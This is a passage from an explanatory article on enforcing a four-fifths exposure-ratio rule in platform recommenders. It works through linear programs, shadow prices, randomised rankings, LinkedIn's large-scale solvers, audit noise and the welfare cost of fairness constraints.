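A platform in this position could apply the rule separately within each area, or exempt businesses that are already at their limit. It could also search for the highest ratio it can reach by testing 0.5, then 0.75 if a solution exists or 0.25 if not, and so on. Seven tests narrow the answer to within 0.01.

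### Two restaurants and 100 users

A small example shows what the solution looks like. Restaurants A and B compete for one slot on the screens of 100 users, who fall into three groups:

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of seeing B without the rule | Chance of seeing B with τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

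Without the rule, everyone sees their favourite. A gets 80 impressions and B gets 20, a ratio of 0.25. Welfare is 60 × 1.0 + 20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.8 = 94.

With τ = 0.8, B needs at least 0.8 times A's exposure. The two exposures add up to 100, so A can have at most 100/1.8 = 55.6 impressions, and B must have at least 44.4. The app therefore has to move 24.4 impressions from A to B, and it should start with the users who lose least. Someone in the second group loses 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and someone in the first group loses 0.6. Moving the whole second group lowers welfare by 20 × 0.2 = 4. The other 4.4 impressions have to come from the first group, which lowers welfare by another 4.4 × 0.6 = 2.7, to 87.3.

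The 7.4% in the table is 4.44 divided by 60. The app could give each user in the first group a 7.4% chance of seeing B. It could also show B to four of them every time, to a fifth user with a probability of 44%, and never to the other 55. Both policies have the same exposure and welfare, so they are equally good solutions to the linear program. Many solvers would return the second kind, because they search the corners of the set of allowed policies, where as few users as possible are shown a business at random. With n businesses and a threshold below 1, there is always an optimal policy in which at most n − 1 users are shown a business at random. An app that wants to treat identical users identically has to add that as a separate requirement.

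### The shadow price

The shadow price of a limit is the welfare that the app would gain if the limit were one unit looser. In the example, the limit is

E(B) − 0.8 · E(A) ≥ 0

Loosening the constraint by one unit means replacing the 0 with −1, so that B may fall one impression short of 80% of A's exposure. Moving one impression from B back to A lowers the left side by 1.8, because B loses 1 and A's gain of 1 is multiplied by 0.8. One unit of slack therefore lets 1/1.8 = 0.56 impressions move. These go back to users in the first group, who gain 0.6 from each impression, so the shadow price is 0.6/1.8 = 1/3.

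This gain per unit of slack holds only for small changes. After eight units, everyone in the first group would see A again. Further slack would help the second group, who gain only 0.2 per impression, so the gain per unit of slack would fall to 0.2/1.8 = 1/9.

The shadow price also tells the app how to change its scores. Each impression of B adds one unit to the left side of the limit, so it earns a bonus of 0.33 on top of its utility. Each impression of A subtracts 0.8 units, so it gets a deduction of 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27. The adjusted scores are:

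| Users | A minus 0.27 | B plus 0.33 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Tie |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.03 | B |
| 20 | 0.03 | 1.13 | B |

Sorting by adjusted score now gives the optimal policy, except that the app has to break the tie in the first group so that 7.4% of the impressions go to B. Users see B only if they prefer A by no more than 0.6, the sum of the bonus and the deduction.

The adjusted scores also show that no policy satisfying the rule has higher welfare than the one in the table. A policy's total adjusted score equals its welfare plus 1/3 times the left side of the limit. If the policy satisfies the rule, the left side isn't negative, so its welfare is at most its total adjusted score. That total is highest when every user sees the restaurant with the higher adjusted score, which gives 60 × 0.733 + 20 × 1.033 + 20 × 1.133 = 87.3, the same as the welfare of the policy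 in the table.

With many businesses, each one at the floor τM gets a bonus, each one at the ceiling M gets a deduction, and those in between keep their original scores. A bonus or deduction can be zero. Because the solver also chooses M, the deductions must add up to τ times the sum of the bonuses. In the example, the deduction of 0.27 is about 0.8 times the bonus of 0.33. If the app divides exposure by d(b), it also divides the bonus or deduction by d(b), so a restaurant with few eligible requests can get a large bonus on each request.

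Other fairness rules lead to the same structure. Celis, Huang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of limits on group rates, the most accurate algorithm adds a correction that depends on the shadow prices to the usual prediction, and predicts yes if the result is above zero. In the ad auctions that Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi study, the best mechanism adds a fixed amount to each advertiser's score for each type of user, then gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest total. An app that already sorts by score could add these bonuses without rebuilding its recommender, but it would first have to find the right bonuses for millions of users.

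### From one slot to a ranked list

Most apps show a list of businesses, not just one. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) included positions in the linear program by using the probability that each item appears in each position. For 20 restaurants, this takes 20 × 20 = 400 variables. Using a separate probability for every possible ranking would take 20!, or about 2.4 quintillion, which is too many to be practical.

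These probabilities form a square table with a row for each item and a column for each position. Every row adds up to 1 because each item has to be somewhere, and every column adds up to 1 because each position holds exactly one item. Such a table is a doubly stochastic matrix. An item's exposure is the sum, over all positions j, of its probability of being in position j times that position's weight wⱼ. Positions below the end of the visible list have a weight of zero. The utility of a list is the sum of each item's exposure times its relevance.

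This utility formula treats a restaurant's value as independent of the others on the page, so a second pizzeria counts as much as the first, even if the user wanted variety.

Singh and Joachims solved the program for one search at a time. If the rule covers a whole platform, the program needs a separate table for each user, and E(b) is the sum of the weighted probabilities of b over all users. The limits τM ≤ E(b) ≤ M stay the same.

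The rule lowers welfare much more if the ratio has to hold for each user than if it has to hold only in total. If the app in the two-restaurant example had to satisfy the rule for every user, each person would see their less preferred restaurant 44% of the time, and welfare would fall from 94 to 71.8. When the rule applies to total exposure, welfare falls only to 87.3, because the app can give B's extra impressions to the people who mind least.

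Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, nevertheless argue for limits on every search, because a system that is fair only on average may favour one group in some searches and the other group in others. This is a serious concern when an employer searches for candidates once, but less so for a restaurant that appears on thousands of screens a week. Their program also allows some inequality, but it limits the difference between each group's average exposure and the overall average, whereas the four-fifths rule would limit a ratio.

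### From probabilities to actual rankings

A user has to see one definite list, so the app needs to turn the table of probabilities into a lottery over rankings. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that this is possible for every doubly stochastic matrix. Suppose the solver returns this table for three restaurants:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
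| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

1. Find a ranking that uses only entries above zero. A, B, C works, with entries of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7.
2. Give this ranking a probability equal to the smallest of those entries, 0.4, and subtract 0.4 from all three.
3. Repeat with what is left. The ranking B, A, C gets 0.3, and then C, A, B gets the last 0.3.

Each round sets at least one entry to zero, so the procedure must end. With N items, a decomposition needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings, which is 5 for three restaurants and 362 for 20.

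With the logarithmic weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, this lottery gives A an exposure of 0.78, B 0.70 and C 0.65. The exposure ratio is 0.83, so the lottery passes. Always showing the order A, B, C would give a ratio of 0.5. No fixed order of three restaurants can pass with these weights, so the lottery is necessary.

Users might be annoyed if the order changed every time they opened the app, so Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity. Someone who repeats a search then gets the same list. Different users still get different lists, and exposure evens out across them.

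A lottery satisfies the rule only in expectation. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) discusses two equally good candidates for one position. A coin flip is fair before the coin lands, but afterwards only one candidate has the position. If the same two compete many times, each wins about half the time, so the outcome is also fair. Outsiders can also check many draws statistically, but they can't tell from one decision whether the employer really flipped a coin. Lotteries therefore suit restaurant listings better than hiring.

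### Three constraints with confusing names

Singh and Joachims tried three definitions of fair exposure. All of them require exact equality between groups, which corresponds to τ = 1.

| Their name for the constraint | What must be equal across groups | What this means for single businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average exposure | Equal exposure |
| Disparate treatment | Average exposure / average relevance | Exposure proportional to relevance |
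| Disparate impact | Average expected clicks / average relevance | Equal exposure |

In the third row, the expected clicks on an item are its exposure times its relevance. For a single business, dividing clicks by relevance leaves only exposure, so the constraint requires equal exposure. Singh and Joachims call the click measure a "clickthrough rate", but they divide clicks by the number of items in the group, not by impressions, so the denominator is fixed and the program stays linear.

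Two of the names come from discrimination law, where they have different meanings. In law, disparate treatment requires intent, whereas Singh and Joachims were drawing an analogy to medicine, with showing an item as the treatment and a click as its effect. To enforce their constraint across racial groups, or between men and women, the platform would have to use group membership when it ranks, which is closer to disparate treatment in the legal sense.

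*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the name "disparate impact" misleading because Singh and Joachims's measure takes relevance into account, whereas the legal concept starts from raw differences in outcomes. Of the three constraints, demographic parity is closest to what the four-fifths rule measures.

Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, renamed the ratios for the second and third constraints the "exposed utility ratio" and the "realized utility ratio". In their view, "exposure the system gives to providers is an impact, not a treatment". *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) still uses the old names, and notes that both ratios equal the plain exposure ratio if every item has a relevance of 1. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines the "disparate impact ratio" as a ratio of selection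 rates that fails below 0.80. A reader who sees a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 therefore has to check which definition applies.

### What Singh and Joachims found

Their tests from 2018 were demonstrations on small sets of data, with no live users. In the first, an employer sees six job applicants, three men followed by three women, whose relevance falls in steps of 0.01 from 0.81 to 0.76. Sorted by relevance, the men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, a ratio of 0.55. (The paper describes this as 30% less exposure, which seems to be the difference between the two averages and not the ratio.)

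Requiring equal average exposure (demographic parity) reduced utility by only 0.4%, from 3.819 to 3.803. The solution was a lottery between two rankings, while the other two constraints each produced a lottery over three. Utility was higher under the disparate treatment constraint than under demographic parity, because it allowed the men slightly more exposure for their slightly higher relevance.

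The loss was small because the applicants were almost equally relevant. Singh and Joachims note that demographic parity ignores relevance, so it would lead to the same lottery even if the women's relevance were only 0.01 to 0.03. With the men at 0.80 to 0.82, the loss would then work out to about 21%.

The disparate treatment constraint has no solution in that case. The men's average relevance is about 40 times the women's, so the constraint requires that they get about 40 times the exposure. But even if they take the top three positions, they get only 1.8 times as much, because the women still have to appear somewhere on the list. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group, which could push the women further down. A delivery app with many more restaurants than slots would rarely have this problem, since it can leave a restaurant off the page.

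The second test used 25 news articles from two sources, with relevance based on readers' ratings. Sorting by relevance put the smaller source's first article in fifth place. Demographic parity moved it up to first or second. The relevance-sorted ranking already nearly satisfied the disparate treatment constraint, so imposing it barely changed utility. The disparate impact constraint reduced utility more, but less than demographic parity did.

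All of these results treat relevance as known, but it is only estimated. A restaurant averaging 3.9 stars from ten reviews may not be better than one averaging 3.8. Singh, Kempe and Joachims account for this uncertainty with another linear program. If a restaurant has a 40% chance of being the best one for a search, a fairness level of 0.8 requires the app to put it first at least 32% of the time, and similar minimums apply to the top two, the top three and so on. Here a restaurant's exposure is measured against its own chances of deserving it, whereas the four-fifths rule measures it against what other restaurants get.

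## How is the program solved at the scale of a platform?

Finding the right bonuses and deductions for two restaurants takes a few lines of arithmetic, but an app with 10 million users and 10,000 restaurants has 100 billion pairs, each with its own probability. Just storing the probabilities takes about 800 gigabytes. If delivery zones limit each user to 300 restaurants, only 3 billion pairs remain, but a list with 20 positions needs a probability for each pair at each position, which brings the total to 60 billion.

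General-purpose solvers struggle at this scale because they work on all the variables and limits together. *Efficient Vertex-Oriented Polytopic Projection for Web-scale Applications* (Ramanath, Keerthi and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such solver needed more than 24 hours for a LinkedIn problem with 100 million variables, on a cluster of up to 800 processors.

### Pricing the limits

Most of the program's limits apply to one user at a time, because each user's probabilities must add up to 1. Only the exposure limits link different users, and there are just two per business, or 20,000 in this example. Dual decomposition replaces each linking limit with a bonus or deduction on that restaurant's score. The correct size of this adjustment is the limit's shadow price.

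Once the multipliers on the exposure constraints are fixed, the app can choose for each user separately by picking the restaurant with the highest adjusted score. A thousand machines can each handle 10,000 users and share only the multipliers and the exposure totals, not the billions of probabilities.

The app finds the prices by trial and error:

1. **Serve.** Choose for every user with the current prices. This can be a simulation on recent data.
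2. **Count.** Add up each restaurant's exposure across all machines.
3. **Compare.** Check each total against the floor τM and the ceiling M.
4. **Adjust.** Raise the bonus of every restaurant below the floor in proportion to its shortfall, and lower the bonuses of those above it, but never below zero. Treat the deductions the same way at the ceiling.
5. **Repeat** until the prices settle.

The app also has to adjust the ceiling M. Raising M increases both the maximum and the minimum exposure for every restaurant, so M should go up if the deductions add up to more than τ times the bonuses, and down if they add up to less. The app could instead try several fixed values of M, each of which gives every restaurant an ordinary minimum and maximum.

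Here is the loop for the two restaurants and 100 users from the previous section, with a threshold of 0.8. It needs only one Lagrange multiplier, which B gets as a bonus, while A gets a deduction of 0.8 times as much. The multiplier rises by 0.002 for each impression B is short of the threshold.

| Round | Bonus for B | Impressions of A | Impressions of B | B's shortfall (0.8 × A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
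| 1 | 0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 72.1 | 27.9 | 29.7 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 63.1 | 36.9 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 60.7 | 39.3 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.239 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 0.1 |

This example includes some smoothing. The app always shows the restaurant with the higher adjusted score if it leads by at least 0.2. If the lead is smaller, the app splits impressions between the two, reaching 50–50 at a tie. Without smoothing, the 60 users in the largest group would all switch to B at once when the bonus passed 1/3. B would then get 40 impressions in most rounds and occasionally 100. It would still average 44.4, but the bonus would never settle.

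LinkedIn's solvers smooth the choice by subtracting a small multiple of the squared probabilities from the objective. Ramanath and colleagues explain that if the multiple is small enough, the solution still solves the original program. Smoothing also guarantees that identical users get identical probabilities, which the plain program doesn't. But it changes the bonuses. An app that took the bonus of 0.239 from the table and sorted by adjusted score would give B only 40 impressions, so it should either keep mixing or make the smoothing very slight.

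### LinkedIn's solvers

LinkedIn solves programs like this for tasks such as matching job ads to members. The constraints described below are mostly fixed budgets or minimums, and none is a four-fifths rule, but they link users in the same way.

*ECLIPSE* (Basu, Ghoting and colleagues, 2020) presents a solver that can handle a trillion variables. It uses the price loop with smoothing and an accelerated update that also takes earlier steps into account. Reducing the error tenfold takes at most about ten times as many rounds, according to the survey *First-Order Methods for Linear Programming* (2024).

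Ramanath and colleagues found that ECLIPSE spent 74% of its time working out each user's probabilities from the adjusted scores. Most of that effort was unnecessary. An exact solution needs a lottery for so few users that, on a large platform, more than 99% get one definite choice. Their solver, DuaLip, therefore checks first whether a single choice is best. On a matching problem with a trillion variables, this cut the time from 11.9 hours to 2.6. (The trillion sounds more forbidding than it is, because only about 10 billion entries in the table of constraints weren't zero.)

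LinkedIn has since moved DuaLip to graphics processors. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the new version on synthetic data with 10,000 items. For 100 million users, one round took 0.27 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 3.33 seconds for the old version. At that speed, 1,000 rounds take four and a half minutes. The researchers also start with strong smoothing, which helps the prices settle quickly, and halve it every 25 rounds to make the final answer accurate.

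*A Light-speed Linear Program Solver for Personalized Recommendation with Diversity Constraints* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a different solver, for pages that each have a single limit on their mix of candidates, such as how many share the viewer's profession. One limit needs only one penalty, so the solver repeatedly tries a penalty, sorts the candidates, checks the mix, and halves the range of possible penalties. With 100 candidates and 10 slots, this took 0.8 milliseconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 14.8. That is fast enough to run whenever someone opens a page, but because the solver handles each page separately, it can't balance exposure across users.

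### What happened when LinkedIn used the prices

*Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace* (Acharya, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a live system for LinkedIn's "People You May Know", which suggests members to connect with. Active members got most of the invitations, and inactive ones got few and lost interest. LinkedIn therefore required that each of a selected set of inactive members receive at least one invitation in expectation, and it capped how many of them each viewer would be shown.

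The program has billions of variables and millions of constraints, and solving it takes up to six hours. LinkedIn stores one weight per inactive member instead of the full policy. When someone opens the page, it multiplies each weight by the chance that the viewer sends an invitation and adds the result to that member's score. This takes a few tens of milliseconds and also works for viewers who weren't in the data.

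Getting the prices right took several attempts:

- At first the solver couldn't handle all the inactive members, so the team solved for a sample of 300,000 and estimated prices for the rest. They also kept the highest price that each member had received on any day. After about ten days, more than half of the inactive members outscored every active one, and accepted invitations fell among all types of members.
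- With a faster solver, the team could include everyone. They set the cap on inactive members per viewer at 5 or 10, which made the minimum hard to meet and drove prices up. Invitations to inactive members rose by as much as 900%, but the acceptance rate for active members fell by up to 30%.
- With a cap of 20, invitations to two groups of inactive members rose by 38% and 26%. In a follow-up test that compared recipients, inactive members accepted about 2–5% more invitations, and the total across all members didn't change significantly.

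LinkedIn then extended the system to almost all of its 850 million members. The solver had also worked correctly in the second attempt, where the harm came from limits that were too strict. A four-fifths rule carries the same risk, because the solver will find whatever dual variables the threshold requires, and the estimated utilities may not show how users will react to the resulting recommendations.

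### Learning what users like

So far we have assumed that the app knows each user's utilities. But a new restaurant has no orders to estimate them from, and the app can't apply an exposure rule well with bad estimates. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called FORM that learns the utilities while enforcing fairness.

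FORM maximises the platform's revenue while guaranteeing each item a fraction of what it would get under a fair benchmark, which the platform chooses. If the platform chooses equal exposure and a fraction of 0.8, every business gets at least 80% of an equal share. This guarantee is weaker than the four-fifths rule because it sets no ceiling, so one business can still get far more than the others. Users have a similar guarantee, measured against their best possible recommendation.

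For each arriving user, FORM does three things:

1. It solves the program with its current estimates, but with the fairness limits slightly loosened. Estimation errors could otherwise rule out the policy that is actually best. The loosening shrinks as the estimates improve.
2. It mixes the solution with some random recommendations, so that it keeps learning about items it would rarely show.
3. It records whether the user bought the item and updates the estimates. A purchase of an item that had a 5% chance of being shown counts 20 times, to make up for all the times the item wasn't shown.

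The random part is large at first. With N items, its share after t users is the cube root of N/t, so with 30 items it is still 25% after 2,000 users and 10% after 30,000.

Chen and colleagues proved that, averaged over T users, the revenue lost compared with the best fair policy and the largest shortfall from any fairness guarantee are both at most proportional to 1/∛T. Both therefore shrink towards zero as T grows, but halving the bound takes eight times as many users. A business may therefore get less than its guarantee early on, and FORM can't detect when this happens because checking the guarantee requires the preferences it is still learning.

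FORM was tested on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with 30 items, five types of user and 2,000 simulated arrivals. In this test, the guarantee covered each item's revenue. With both fairness fractions at 0.2, the platform lost less than 10% of its maximum revenue. Two older methods, including FairRec, lost about 38%, but they are not designed to protect revenue and are meant to produce much more equality than a fraction of 0.2 requires. Every item's revenue came close to its guarantee or exceeded it, even when the fraction was 0.8.

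### Correcting as users arrive

An app can also correct exposure as it makes recommendations, instead of solving the program overnight. *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia, 2025) does this for bundles, which are sets of items that go together, such as a restaurant and a bar within walking distance. Each group of producers has a target share of the recommendations and must get at least 1 − ε times that share, where ε is the tolerance.

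A tolerance of 0.2 looks like the four-fifths rule but is looser. If two groups each have a target of 50%, one may get 40% and the other 60%, a ratio of 0.67. Guaranteeing a ratio of at least 0.8 requires a tolerance of about 0.11.

The exact method keeps a running count of how far each group is above or below its minimum, and finds the best bundle that leaves no group below its minimum. The tolerance can start at nearly twice its final value and tighten during the session, which gives the app more freedom early on. If the session has no natural end, the app resets the counts after a fixed number of users.

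Choosing a bundle is an integer program because the value of each item depends on the others, so the exact method is slow. It took 13 seconds per user with 100 candidate businesses from Yelp. A simpler method, which takes less than 0.01 seconds, fills the bundle one item at a time and adds a bonus for groups that are behind. An adaptive version doubles the weight of that bonus when fairness falls below the target and halves it when fairness is comfortably above. Over 500 users, fairness settled just above the target. The simple and exact methods gave about equally good results when the simple one could search 500 candidates and the exact one only 50.

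Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, apply a similar idea to financial content, where each category should get a set share of the top position. Their simplest controller adds this correction to a category's predicted click rate:

correction = α × (target share − share so far) × uncertainty / time remaining

Here α sets the overall strength. A category that is behind gets a boost, and one that is ahead gets a penalty. The correction is larger when the prediction is uncertain, since the app then has less reason to trust its original order. It also grows as the deadline approaches. (Time presumably means the fraction of the period left. If it were a count of impressions, as the printed algorithm has it, the correction would be close to zero for almost all of a 100,000-impression test.)

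In a simulation with five categories, the most-shown category originally had the top position 28.0% of the time and the least-shown 11.5%, a ratio of 0.41. The controller changed these shares to 20.9% and 19.3%, a ratio of 0.92, and the predicted loss of engagement was 2.6%. With predictions trained on data from a video app, the ratio rose from 0.65 to 0.97 at a predicted loss of 0.2%. Chinta and colleagues also trained two neural networks to make the corrections, but each left the ratio below 0.8 in one of the two settings.

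In both settings, the categories that started ahead stayed slightly ahead, because the correction depends on the remaining gap and a category must stay a little behind to keep its boost. A price, by contrast, keeps its value after the gap has closed.

FARE hasn't been tested on anything like a delivery app. The experiments used at most ten categories, all of them appeared on every page, and no real users saw the results. Chinta and colleagues also didn't test a version without the uncertainty term, so we can't tell how much that term contributes.

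### Expected and actual impressions

The linear program controls expected impressions, but a restaurant owner or an auditor counts actual ones. Suppose two restaurants each have 100 expected impressions in a week, and each impression is an independent draw. Each restaurant's actual count then has a variance of about 100, so its standard deviation is about 10.

Restaurant X fails against restaurant Y if X − 0.8Y is below zero. This difference averages 100 − 80 = 20. Its variance is 100 + 0.8² × 100 = 164, so its standard deviation is 12.8. X fails if the difference is more than 20/12.8 = 1.56 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 5.9%. Y can fail against X in the same way, so the pair misses the 0.8 ratio in about 12% of weeks, even though the app treats both restaurants identically.

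A longer audit period reduces this, but only if the expected ratio is safely above 0.8:

| Expected impressions of the leading restaurant | Chance of failing if the expected ratio is 1 | If it is 0.9 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 22% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.5% | 50% |

The last column matters most because a program that maximises welfare usually leaves some restaurants with an expected ratio of exactly 0.8, the limit, and those will fail about half of all audits, however long the audit period. To pass 95% of the time, a platform would need an expected ratio of about 0.86 if the leading restaurant is expected to get 1,000 impressions, and 0.82 if it is expected to get 10,000.

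With more restaurants, chance is more likely to push the lowest impression count below four-fifths of the highest. If an app treats 100 restaurants identically, each needs about 750 expected impressions for the counts to pass the four-fifths rule 95% of the time. Restaurants that average 40 impressions a day take about 19 days to reach that number.

Real impressions can also be noisier than independent draws. If the lottery depends on the user's identity, as Singh and Joachims suggested, someone who opens the app five times a week always sees the same restaurant, so 100 impressions from such users come from only 20 draws. The two identical restaurants would then fail in over 40% of weeks. But with a much longer audit period, a restaurant could go unseen for a week and still pass based on its monthly total.

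Alternatively, an auditor could allow a fixed number of missing impressions, like the allowance K in Nasr and Tschantz's rule for ads. If two restaurants expect 80 and 100 impressions, an allowance of 20 cuts the chance of failing the four-fifths rule from 50% to about 5%. At 8,000 and 10,000 impressions, an allowance of 20 would barely help, and reaching 5% would take about 200. If the draws are independent, the allowance should grow with the square root of the number of impressions.

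An app that corrects itself from actual counts can use a smaller allowance. If it shows a restaurant next whenever that restaurant has fallen behind, the gap doesn't keep growing with the number of draws, so a fixed K can be enough.

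## What does the constraint cost users and the platform?

To meet an exposure ratio, an app has to show some users a business they like less. The cost depends on the threshold and on how many users barely mind. For the two restaurants and 100 users from the linear program, it looks like this:

| Threshold τ | Impressions of A | Impressions of B | Welfare | Share of welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
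| No rule (ratio 0.25) | 80 | 20 | 94 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 90.5 | 3.7% |
| 2/3 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 4.3% |
| 0.8 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 87.3 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 84 | 10.6% |

The last column is the price of fairness, the share of user utility that the rule takes away.

The curve has a kink at a ratio of 2/3. At that point, all 20 users who lose only 0.2 by switching already see B, so every further impression has to come from users who lose 0.6. Raising the ratio from 0.25 to 2/3 therefore reduces welfare by 4 units, while the shorter step from 2/3 to 1 reduces it by 6. A real platform has thousands of groups of users, so its curve would have many small kinks instead of one.

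### Who pays?

At τ = 0.8, users lose 7.1% of their utility on average, but the loss is uneven across the three groups. The 20 users with little preference between A and B lose 22% each, which accounts for 60% of the total loss. The 60 who strongly prefer A lose 4.4% on average, and the 20 who prefer B lose nothing.

This gives flexible users a reason to look picky. Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022), in *Who Pays?*, describe a tactic they call ε-bossiness, in which a user gives the app a misleading profile and accepts slightly worse recommendations to avoid a larger loss from the fairness rule. Suppose one of the 20 flexible users orders only from A until the app groups them with the 60. That user now sees A 91% of the time and gains 0.18. B must still get its 44.4 impressions, so the 60 users who really prefer A lose a total of 0.55. Farastu and colleagues offer no data on whether anyone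 does this, and few people would skip meals they like to train an app.

One proposed defence against the tactic is for the app to put a minimum number of protected items in every list, but users may learn to ignore the slots reserved for them. Another is to cap what any one user can lose, which wouldn't stop the tactic but would limit the damage to others.

Capping users' losses lowers total welfare further. If the app in the example makes the largest percentage loss as small as possible, it shows B to 21% of the first group and 58% of the flexible users, and everyone in those two groups loses 13%. Total welfare falls to 84.0, compared with 87.3 under full equality without the cap.

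### When is fairness nearly free?

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, asked what makes the price of fairness high or low. In their model the platform recommends one item to each user, and a successful recommendation is worth the same to the user and the item, as with a click or a purchase. They measure both sides against the best that the platform could do for them:

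- A user's normalised utility is their expected utility divided by the utility of their favourite item.
- An item's normalised utility is the utility it gets from all users divided by what it would get if every user saw it.

The platform makes the worst-off user as well off as possible, provided that the worst-off item gets at least a fraction γ of the most that any policy could guarantee every item. The price of fairness is the percentage drop in the worst-off user's normalised utility when γ goes from 0 to 1. This measure is therefore stricter than the average loss in the table above.

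This limit also isn't a four-fifths rule, even at γ = 0.8. In the two-restaurant example, the best guarantee gives each restaurant 61.6% of what it would get if everyone saw it, so γ = 0.8 lowers the minimum for B to 49.3%. An app that maximised welfare under this limit would give B about 35 impressions and A 65, an exposure ratio of 0.54, which is below the 0.8 a four-fifths rule would require.

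A small example from the paper shows why tastes matter. Suppose every user values their favourite of two items at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If half of the users prefer each item, the platform can show everyone their favourite. Users then get 100% of their best possible utility and each item gets 90% of its own maximum, so there is no trade-off between users and items.

If all users prefer the first item, each impression of the second lowers some user's utility by 0.8. The fairest policy for the items splits impressions 50–50, which leaves users with 56% of their best utility. More generally, if users value the less popular item at ε, Greenwood and colleagues show that the normalised utilities of the worst-off user and the worst-off item can't add up to more than 1 + ε. When ε is small, almost all of the second item's gain comes out of users' utility.

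They then proved a more general result for any number of items and two types of users with exactly opposite rankings. The price of fairness is lowest when the two types are equally common, and it rises as one type becomes more common than the other. With the two items above, the price is 0% for a 50–50 population, 12% for 70–30, 29% for 90–10 and 44% when everyone agrees. With more items, it can stay above zero even at 50–50, because the platform still has to show someone the item in the middle of both rankings, which is nobody's favourite.

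The proof relies on the structure of linear programs, which ensures that there is always a best policy in which the two types share at most one item. Every other item goes to a single type, which makes the problem simple enough to solve with a formula.

For a delivery app, the same threshold could therefore make recommendations only slightly worse for users in a city where people want different things, but much worse in a suburb where everyone wants pizza from the same restaurant. Greenwood and colleagues advise platforms to apply item fairness to the whole population rather than to separate sub-markets. That is awkward for an app with delivery zones, since applying the four-fifths rule area by area was one way to make it feasible.

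### Users the platform doesn't know

The discussion so far has assumed that the app knows what every user likes. But it knows little about new users, so it may assume that they have average tastes. Greenwood and colleagues argue that this can make new users bear most of the constraint's burden.

Suppose 100 users can order from a vegan café, a steakhouse or a mediocre diner. Forty love the café, 40 love the steakhouse, and 20 are new. Everyone values their favourite at 1, the diner at 0.2 and the remaining place at 0. Half of the new users prefer the café and half prefer the steakhouse, but the app can't tell who prefers which, so it estimates that each new user values the café and the steakhouse at 0.5 each and the diner at 0.2.

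With no rule, the app shows each new user the café or the steakhouse and is right half the time. An exposure ratio of 0.8 requires at least 28.6 impressions for the diner. Showing the diner to a known user lowers utility by 0.8, but showing it to a new user seems to lower utility by only 0.3, so the app shows it to all 20 new users and 8.6 known ones. On average, new users lose 60% of their utility and known users lose about 9%.

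The program picks users who appear flexible. New users appear flexible only because the app has averaged two strong tastes into one weak one, so picking them is correct given the data it has.

Greenwood and colleagues proved how much bad estimates of users' tastes can hurt the worst-off user in a similar setting, again with two opposite types of user plus new users. They compared that user's true utility with what it would be if the platform knew everyone's tastes. With no fairness constraint, the platform can keep the loss from bad estimates to at most half. With the strictest constraint, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100% in some cases, even though the platform is trying to help the worst-off user.

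### A test on research papers

To test whether these effects occur with real data, the researchers built a prototype recommender for arXiv, a server for research papers. The items were 14,307 computer-science papers from 2020, and the users were 20,512 authors who had posted papers both in 2020 and earlier. The recommender compared the words in each new paper's abstract with those in a user's earlier papers, and used the similarity of the closest match as the new paper's utility to that user. These scores helped predict which papers a user would later cite, but explained only a small part of the variation.

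Without a fairness constraint, more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of reaching any user, even when there were as many users as papers.

For the main test, Greenwood and colleagues drew 200 papers and 500 authors at random and solved the problem at 50 values of γ. They repeated this ten times. Then they did the same with groups of similar authors, which they found by sorting all the authors into 41 clusters. The results matched the theory fairly well:

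- Up to about γ = 0.9, item fairness cost the worst-off user fairly little on average. Close to γ = 1, the cost rose steeply.
- The cost was higher among similar authors than in the mixed population.

Strict fairness did not hurt new users more than others. To simulate new users, the researchers hid the data on a random 10% of users and gave each of them the average scores of the rest. These users got poor recommendations at every level of γ. The gap between them and users with known tastes was smaller near γ = 1, because strict fairness worsened recommendations even when the platform knew users' tastes, while recommendations based on guessed tastes were already poor.

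In smaller tests with 20 papers and 40 authors, the researchers tried other definitions of fairness, such as the total utility of the three worst-off users or items. Under some of these, bad estimates did cause larger losses at very high γ. The researchers found no such increase when they counted an item's exposure instead of its utility, which is closer to an exposure rule for businesses, and mixed tastes still reduced the losses.

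Word overlap between abstracts is also a rough measure of how useful a paper is to a reader, and diners in one neighbourhood may have much more similar tastes than computer scientists do.

### What if users see ten items?

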